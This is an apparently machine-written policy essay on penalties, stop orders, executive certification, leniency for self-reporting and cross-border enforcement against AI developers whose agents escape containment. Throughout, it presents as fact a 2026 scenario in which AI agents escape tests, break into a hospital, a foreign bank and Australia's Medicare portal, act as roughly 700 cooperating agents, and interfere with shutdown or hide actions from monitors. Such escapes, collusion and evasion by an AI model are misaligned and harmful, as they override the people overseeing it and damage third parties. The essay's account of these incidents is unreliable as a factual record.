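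Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping a month of containment checks and releasing its model a month early. If regulators catch one in four such breaches, four breaches earn $2 billion and lead on average to one fine. The fine must therefore exceed $2 billion to make skipping the checks unprofitable.

The EU's 3% limit can reach that level only for a very large company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), which cites the company's prospectus, where annual accounts must be audited. Its limit would be about $138 million. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially, but Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13 billion for its 2025 revenue, which would make its limit about $390 million.

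Some published revenue figures are much larger. OpenAI had $50 billion in "annualized revenue" at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). This measure combines active subscriptions with recent usage projected over a year, so it is partly a forecast and can't be used to calculate the limit.

The table applies Becker's condition to four possible maximum fines, including those for turnovers of $40 billion and $70 billion, which the leading developers may soon reach.

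| Maximum fine | Average cost per breach if regulators catch one in four | Chance of detection needed to outweigh a $500 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | $250,000 | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $138 million (3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue) | $34 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| $1.2 billion (3% of $40 billion) | $300 million | 42% |
| $2.1 billion (3% of $70 billion) | $525 million | 24% |

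If regulators catch one breach in four, only the largest fine deters a developer, and only barely. Regulators usually keep the maximum for the worst cases, and cases take years. If the developer pays a $2.1 billion fine three years after the breach and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the fine is worth about $1.6 billion at the time of the breach. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the developer's expected fine is less than $400 million, so the breach is profitable again.

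The EU's limit also depends on timing, because it is based on the previous financial year. In EU competition cases, that means the year before the decision. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. If the second half matches it, the limit on a fine in 2027 would be about $977 million, seven times the limit in 2026.

American attorneys general can increase the total fine by counting several violations, but California would need 2,000 violations at $1 million each to reach $2 billion. Even if a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control in the state's complaint against OpenAI as a separate violation of SB 53, which is doubtful, the total would be about $80 million.

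Developers also lose customers and face lawsuits when a breach becomes public, so fines are not the only deterrent. With a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, raising the chance of detection from 25% to 42% would deter developers about as much as raising the maximum to $2 billion. Mandatory gateway logs might be an easier way to increase deterrence than reopening the debate over fines.

### Harm larger than the company

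The fine needed to deter a breach can be more than a company could pay. If a breach would earn a company $500 million and regulators would catch it only once in 1,000 times, the fine would have to exceed $500 billion to deter it. A company the size of Anthropic, which had total assets of $147 billion at the end of June, could not pay that.

Bankruptcy therefore limits fines just as it limits liability. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. Compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses would partly address it, but the law also needs a way to stop dangerous conduct before it causes harm.

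### Orders to stop

A stop order costs a developer more when the model is more valuable, so legislators don't have to guess the right dollar amount in advance. If each month off the market costs the developer $500 million, an order lasting more than four months deters as much as a fine above $2 billion.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the US secretary of homeland security this power. The act would cover systems that took over $100 million of computing to train, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users and shut the system down.

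The secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Officials would then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

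Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Over 30 days, the higher fine could reach $600 million, slightly more than the gain in the example. But a model that brings in $40 billion a year earns about $110 million a day, so its developer might prefer to pay the fine and keep the model running. The secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied the resulting court order would risk much harsher penalties.

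The bill has two bigger weaknesses. Its exclusion for structured testing limits the shutdown power as well as the reporting duty. It also defines loss of control so broadly that a system pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend could count. A statement from Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the power as a response to catastrophic harm, but a chatbot that annoyed its customers might arguably meet this definition. After the suspension of Fable 5, developers have good reason to want a narrower trigger.

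The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is a better trigger because officials could act before anybody was hurt, including during testing. Neither bill has passed. Lieu wanted his to pass before the current Congress ends, but it was still in committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. CSIS found that none of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept the shutdown duty from California's vetoed SB 1047.

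### Losing a market or a licence

The Commission could hurt a developer more by withdrawing a model than by fining it. A developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $8 billion a year in sales if the EU banned its models. After about 55 days, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine of $1.2 billion. But European customers would also lose the models, and the developer could keep testing them elsewhere.

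Withdrawing a licence is a harsher penalty, though frontier developers in the United States and the EU don't currently need one to train a model. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shows the danger. After a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, it gave up its right to audit listed American companies and collapsed. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

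A regulator is unlikely to use a penalty that would destroy a major developer, and the developer will know this. A threat to narrow the developer's licence would be more believable. For example, a developer whose agents repeatedly escape could lose permission to run hacking tests until an outside engineer approves its network. Its customers could keep using its existing models in the meantime.

### Named executives

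Fines and stop orders cost shareholders money, but the manager who skipped the checks may already have collected a bonus. Legal duties on individual managers are meant to deal with this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify its accounts. If they knowingly certify a false report, they risk up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if they do so wilfully.

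In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys used American companies' accounts from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how much companies used two ways of making profits look better. Companies can adjust accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation of estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions rose after 2002.

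The study compares periods before and after the law, so it can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the new audit rules or Enron's collapse. It still suggests that managers cut back on conduct that had become risky and replaced some of it with conduct that was harder to punish. AI executives who had to certify their formal containment tests might likewise move risky work into "internal use".

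British banks provide more favourable but weaker evidence. Since 2016, senior bankers have had to accept responsibility in writing for particular parts of the business. In a survey the Prudential Regulation Authority published in 2020, about 95% of firms said the rules had improved behaviour, but they were reporting on their own behaviour to their regulator.

Certification also doesn't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005 after he said they had deceived him.

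An AI executive should therefore certify specific facts, such as that the gateway was recording every connection and that staff had reviewed its alarms, rather than promise that a model is "safe", a claim that would be nearly impossible to disprove.

### Criminal charges

Prosecutors can charge people for things they did deliberately, such as deleting logs, signing a false certificate or defying a stop order, without having to show that anyone intended an agent to break into a server. Crowell & Moring cites news reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards.

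American law sometimes goes further and punishes executives who failed to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. His fine was $250. This approach would make careless AI executives liable too, but prison would be too harsh for someone who hadn't known about the danger.

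There is only weak evidence that prosecuting companies changes their conduct. *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, pooled dozens of studies and found that punishment alone had no consistent deterrent effect. Regular inspections combined with advice looked more promising, and combining several measures deterred offences most reliably. The studies covered different offences and many had weak designs, so the review doesn't show that prosecution is useless.

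Boeing's case is also discouraging. In May 2024, the Justice Department said the company had broken its 2021 agreement over the 737 MAX by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request.

Publicity may do more to change a developer's behaviour. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied American workplace safety regulators, who generally issued a press release when an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, often $40,000. Johnson compared the areas around workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. He estimated that regulators would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. AI incidents already make headlines,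 so a press release might matter less to a frontier developer than to a local factory.

### Lower penalties for prompt reports

Heavy penalties have a serious drawback, because they give developers a reason to hide escapes. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily reported their incidents to the Commission, but a developer that expected a $2 billion fine if it reported one might say nothing, and the victims would find out later or never.

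In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed charging violators who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay, on average, if they stayed silent. Suppose the fine is $2.4 billion and regulators catch one hidden breach in four. Staying silent then costs the developer $600 million on average. If the law charges $550 million to a developer that reports itself, reporting costs less than silence but more than the $500 million the developer gained from the breach.

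This works only if the full fine is large. With a maximum of $1.2 billion, staying silent costs $300 million on average, so a developer would report only if that cost less, and the breach would still be profitable. The developer must also think it is likely enough to be caught. If it puts the chance at only 5%, staying silent costs an average of $120 million even under the $2.4 billion fine, and it won't pay $550 million to confess.

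Price-fixing cases suggest that leniency can work. In 1993 the US Justice Department expanded the immunity it offered to the first cartel member to confess. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) fitted an economic model to 20 years of federal cases and estimated that leniency cut the formation of new cartels by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. Nobody can observe undiscovered cartels, so these figures depend on the model. Cartel members also fear that a partner will confess first, whereas a single AI developer mainly fears exposure by its own employees and victims.

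Aviation has the best-known system for learning from mistakes without punishing people for them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons. The FAA will generally not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days and have had no violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes or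 accidents. The system has received about two million reports, but NASA warns that they can't be used to measure how common a problem is because reporting is voluntary.

An AI version of aviation's reporting scheme should cover near misses, such as an agent that gets past one safeguard but not the next. A break-in at a hospital would count as an accident, so the developer would have to report it publicly and could get at best a reduced fine. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are very few frontier developers and readers would know at once who had written a report about 700 cooperating agents.

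The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which can spare an airline a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA finds it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying some of them for several days with the approval of an FAA supervisor. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. An AI regulator should likewise not reduce a developer's penalty until the developer has stopped the test and warned the victim, and the officials who work with the developer every day shouldn't make that decision.

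## Can the rules reach across borders and bind states that stay out?

A $2 billion fine deters nobody if the regulator can't collect it. Suppose a court in Barbados fines an American developer whose AI agent hacked a bank there. If the developer has no office, money or paying customers in Barbados, the court needs help from American judges, who generally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

### Markets, courts and chips

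A country's strongest tool is usually access to its own market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are, and most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that earns $8 billion a year there will probably spend $20 million to comply. If complying with similar rules in Barbados cost as much and the developer earned only $2 million a year there, it would leave. Even the EU can't be sure companies will offer their products there. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

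A law can also cover conduct abroad. Parts of the AI Act apply to a foreign company if someone in the EU uses its system's output. But these rules are hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Europe. Between 2022 and 2024, French, Italian, Greek and Dutch regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €96 million in total for breaking privacy law. Clearview had no European office, and the Dutch regulator complained that earlier fines had not changed its conduct.

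Victims who win compensation have better odds of collecting it, because most American states enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction over the defendant. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 would make this more predictable, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. The Convention also suits AI break-ins poorly, because its rule for accident claims covers only injuries and damage to tangible property, which may not include corrupted data. The rule also requires the act that caused the harm to have happened in the country whose court gave the judgment, and an agent running on a Californian server arguably acted in California.

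The United States can also reach foreign companies by controlling exports of the chips they need. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Russia or about twenty other places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

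The rule limits training more than use. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, whereas a handful of them can run an agent. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around existing chip restrictions, and it does not deal with safe testing. A government could still use the same licences for safety, for example by requiring data centres to keep gateway logs for customers who test agents.

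There are two doubts about relying on chips. The first is whether the bureau has authority over rented computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that export rules did not cover such rentals, and that it had pushed for a new law to give it that authority. The second is that the chips may lose their importance. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy and building its own instead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

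| Tool | Model sold abroad | Model used only by its developer | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Works in a large market | Nothing to ban, unless the condition covers the whole company | Can stop official releases and most business use, but not private copies |
| Duties on conduct abroad | Work if the developer has assets within reach | Hard to check without access to the laboratory | Reach the original developer, but rarely an anonymous user |
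| Foreign court judgments | Can compensate victims | Can do so after an escape, if the victim can trace it | Useless if nobody can find the user |
| Chips and cloud services | Can cut off computing power | Can slow training, but hardly affect a small test | Cannot recall copies |

A jurisdiction with a large market could regulate internal testing by placing conditions on the company instead of the model. The EU, for example, could bar a developer from selling any model in Europe unless it followed the containment rule in all its laboratories, including those in California. The AI Act contains no such condition today.

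Nothing comparable would work for open weights once thousands of people have copied them. The November export rule removed an American control on sending some model weights abroad, but that control had covered only unpublished weights, and the government had never enforced it.

### Pressure on outsiders in shipping, finance and chemicals

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and some of these countries enforce maritime safety conventions poorly. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. An inspector can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. Inspectors treat ships from countries that never joined a convention no more favourably than ships from countries that did. The authorities now carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detain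 a ship in about 4% of them.

In *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff estimated from 4,080 Swedish inspections that inspecting a ship cut the number of defects found at its next inspection by 63%. Inspectors tend to pick ships that look bad, so some of these ships might have improved anyway, but the drop is large.

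The ships with the worst inspection records have usually belonged to small registries, such as those of Togo and the Comoros. Inspectors check American and Chinese ships too, but port inspections were never a way to change a great power's policy. AI agents also have no equivalent of a port, since an agent can get into a foreign bank's systems without passing an inspector.

The Financial Action Task Force named a great power, Russia, among 15 uncooperative countries and territories on its first public list in June 2000. Russia passed a law against money laundering in 2001, came off the list in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. At the time it wanted foreign investment and membership of Western-led bodies, and being listed put these at risk.

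In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being put on the "grey" list reduced capital inflows to emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6% of GDP. That would be $760 million for a country with a $10 billion economy.

The task force has never listed the United States. In 2016 its assessors gave the country their lowest mark for transparency about who really owns companies. Congress passed a law to address this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not return Russia to a list, though Ukraine asked it to.

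The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading those chemicals with non-members. It could take effect only once at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, so a country that stayed out would lose access to most of the market. Every UN member eventually joined, and use of the chemicals has fallen by about 98% since 1990.

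The trade limits probably helped to bring in exporters such as South Korea, but China and India also got money. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund of $160 million over three years to help poorer countries comply, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, which both later did. The United States was never a target because it had pushed for the treaty, and its largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

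China later had trouble keeping its promise. World emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose after 2012. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up its inspections and the emissions fell again, without any trade sanctions. Breaches of a containment rule could also be detected from abroad, because a foreign victim's logs can reveal a breach without access to the country where it started. Breaches of a limit on training would be harder to detect this way, because training leaves much weaker traces abroad.

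### What trade law allows

A coalition that restricted American or Chinese AI would have to defend itself under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade allows mandatory product standards as long as they don't discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Countries must normally base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. If a rule serves such an aim and follows an international standard, WTO judges presume that it doesn't restrict trade more than necessary, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

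A coalition can't get this protection by calling its own rulebook international. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members. So the coalition should let American and Chinese experts help write its containment standard, even if their governments refuse to adopt it.

Another trade case, this one about shrimp, bears on proposals to certify countries for AI safety. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, which was rigid and treated some countries better than others. It accepted a more flexible version in 2001. A similar ban on AI imports might also survive if a country could get certified under different rules that protected people equally well.

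These two cases concern goods, but a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services has its own exceptions for safety, public order and security, and a country's duties depend partly on what it promised for each type of service. Antigua and Barbuda relied on such a promise to challenge American limits on online gambling, and largely won in 2005. The United States kept the limits. In 2007 an arbitrator let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year, far less than the $3.4 billion it asked for. Barbados could expect similar trouble enforcing a victory against the United States.

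A government could also invoke the WTO's security exception. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that judges may review such claims, but the United States disagrees. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can block a final ruling by appealing.

Trade law is unlikely to stop a determined coalition from applying its AI rules to states that stay out, and it is just as unlikely to protect the coalition from retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

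### When a state answers for a private developer

The bank's government could instead make a claim against the United States. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual rules in 2001. A state is responsible for its own officials and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Merely licensing or funding a company is not enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had helped finance, train and equip the Contra rebels but was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which the rebels committed them.

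A private developer testing an agent for its own purposes is much further from government control than the Contras were. But if the Pentagon were running the agent, the United States would probably be responsible even if the break-in went beyond anyone's orders.

A state can also be at fault for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by private parties, which lawyers call a failure of due diligence. The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage, and an arbitral tribunal added $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence proves the harm. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments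 to monitor them.

After 2026, Washington can hardly claim not to know that AI agents escape, so doing nothing would look increasingly careless. But governments disagree about whether international law requires due diligence for computer networks, and the UN has endorsed it only as a voluntary norm. Barbados would also struggle to get a hearing, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, whereas Canada had agreed to arbitration. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the lack of common national rules leaves governments and companies less able to apply shared rules on attribution when harm crosses a border.

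Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for any damage its space object does on the ground, even if a private company launched it and everyone took reasonable care.

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, claimed C$6 million, and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union did not admit liability. A great power still paid a smaller country for an accident, though the satellite belonged to the state rather than to a private company.

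Suppose a similar treaty covered AI agents and the bank had lost $20 million. Barbados would have to prove only whose agent it was and what damage it did. The United States would owe the money and could recover it from the developer. If it settled for half the claim, as the Soviet Union did, the bank would get $10 million. A commission can hear disputes under the space convention, but its award is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be.

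An AI treaty would also have to decide which country counts as the launching state. A Canadian company might run an American developer's agent on a server in Ireland, and the agent might carry out an attack. Space law makes all the launching states jointly liable, and an AI treaty could do the same for the United States and Canada. Ireland should be liable only if its authorities knew about the attack and let it continue. Open-weight models would be much harder to cover, because the original developer's country would be liable indefinitely for copies run by strangers. Few governments would accept that without restricting the publication of model weights.

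### Where the powers stood in December 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. In September 2026, the two countries held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

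Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold. Only a few US states have so far required such reports, and some of their rules would not cover an ordinary break-in.

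Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements. By contrast, an official American summary included Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement does not cover civilian tests like those of July.

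On the same day, Trump told other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The next round of AI talks was due on the 27th, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but it is unclear whether it took place. China also wants the UN to remain the "main channel" for AI governance, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

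The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November. It is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to work with Congress but said it would take time. A friendlier Congress can pass domestic rules, subject to Trump's veto, but it can't negotiate a treaty. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

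Britain has the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on an AI "compact" whose principles include human control, transparency and independent verification, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. A person familiar with the government's discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Britain was likely to avoid any substantive move when it took over from the United States in Miami in December (enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico article).

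The G20 works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so the United States or China could weaken a declaration or ignore it. Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not yet made binding at home.

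### A coalition first or a deal between rivals first

A coalition could start without waiting for Trump or Xi, perhaps with the 32 countries that backed the September call for an international institution. If its members provided 30% of a developer's $40 billion in annual revenue, the developer would lose $12 billion a year by leaving those markets, so it should accept a containment rule that costs it even $500 million.

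In June the US government cut foreigners off from two American models for 18 days. A coalition of AI customers that banned the same models would cut off its own people, hospitals and banks. It would have even less influence over a Chinese developer that gives its weights away and earns little abroad. It would also lack the advantages of the Montreal Protocol's founders, who had most of the market and included the United States.

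A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier developers from the start, and neither country could complain that the other was free to ignore the rule. Other countries could join later. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water among themselves, and more than 100 countries have since joined. However, the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. They might also settle on a rule that protects them from each other's AI agents but doesn't protect other countries, such as Barbados.

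The coalition should adopt binding rules without waiting for a bilateral deal, because nobody has offered one that contains any. It should start with containment and incident reporting, which impose modest burdens, and let other states join on equal terms. The incident channel can develop at the same time.

The best evidence that a coalition's rules can reach across borders would be American developers following its containment rule in their American laboratories, as shown by gateway logs that outside auditors had checked. Escapes should then become rarer at those developers than at others that don't sell in the coalition. If a developer withheld a popular model from the coalition and the members quickly granted it an exemption, other developers would learn that they could ignore the rule.

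The incident channel should be judged by whether the US and China use it to tell each other bad news early. Australia waited 84 days to hear that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. The channel would be working if the US told China about a similar break-in within a few days, before China had found it, and China did the same in return. If, after a year or two, they had used it only to share incidents already in the news, there would be little reason to expect it to lead to a binding agreement.
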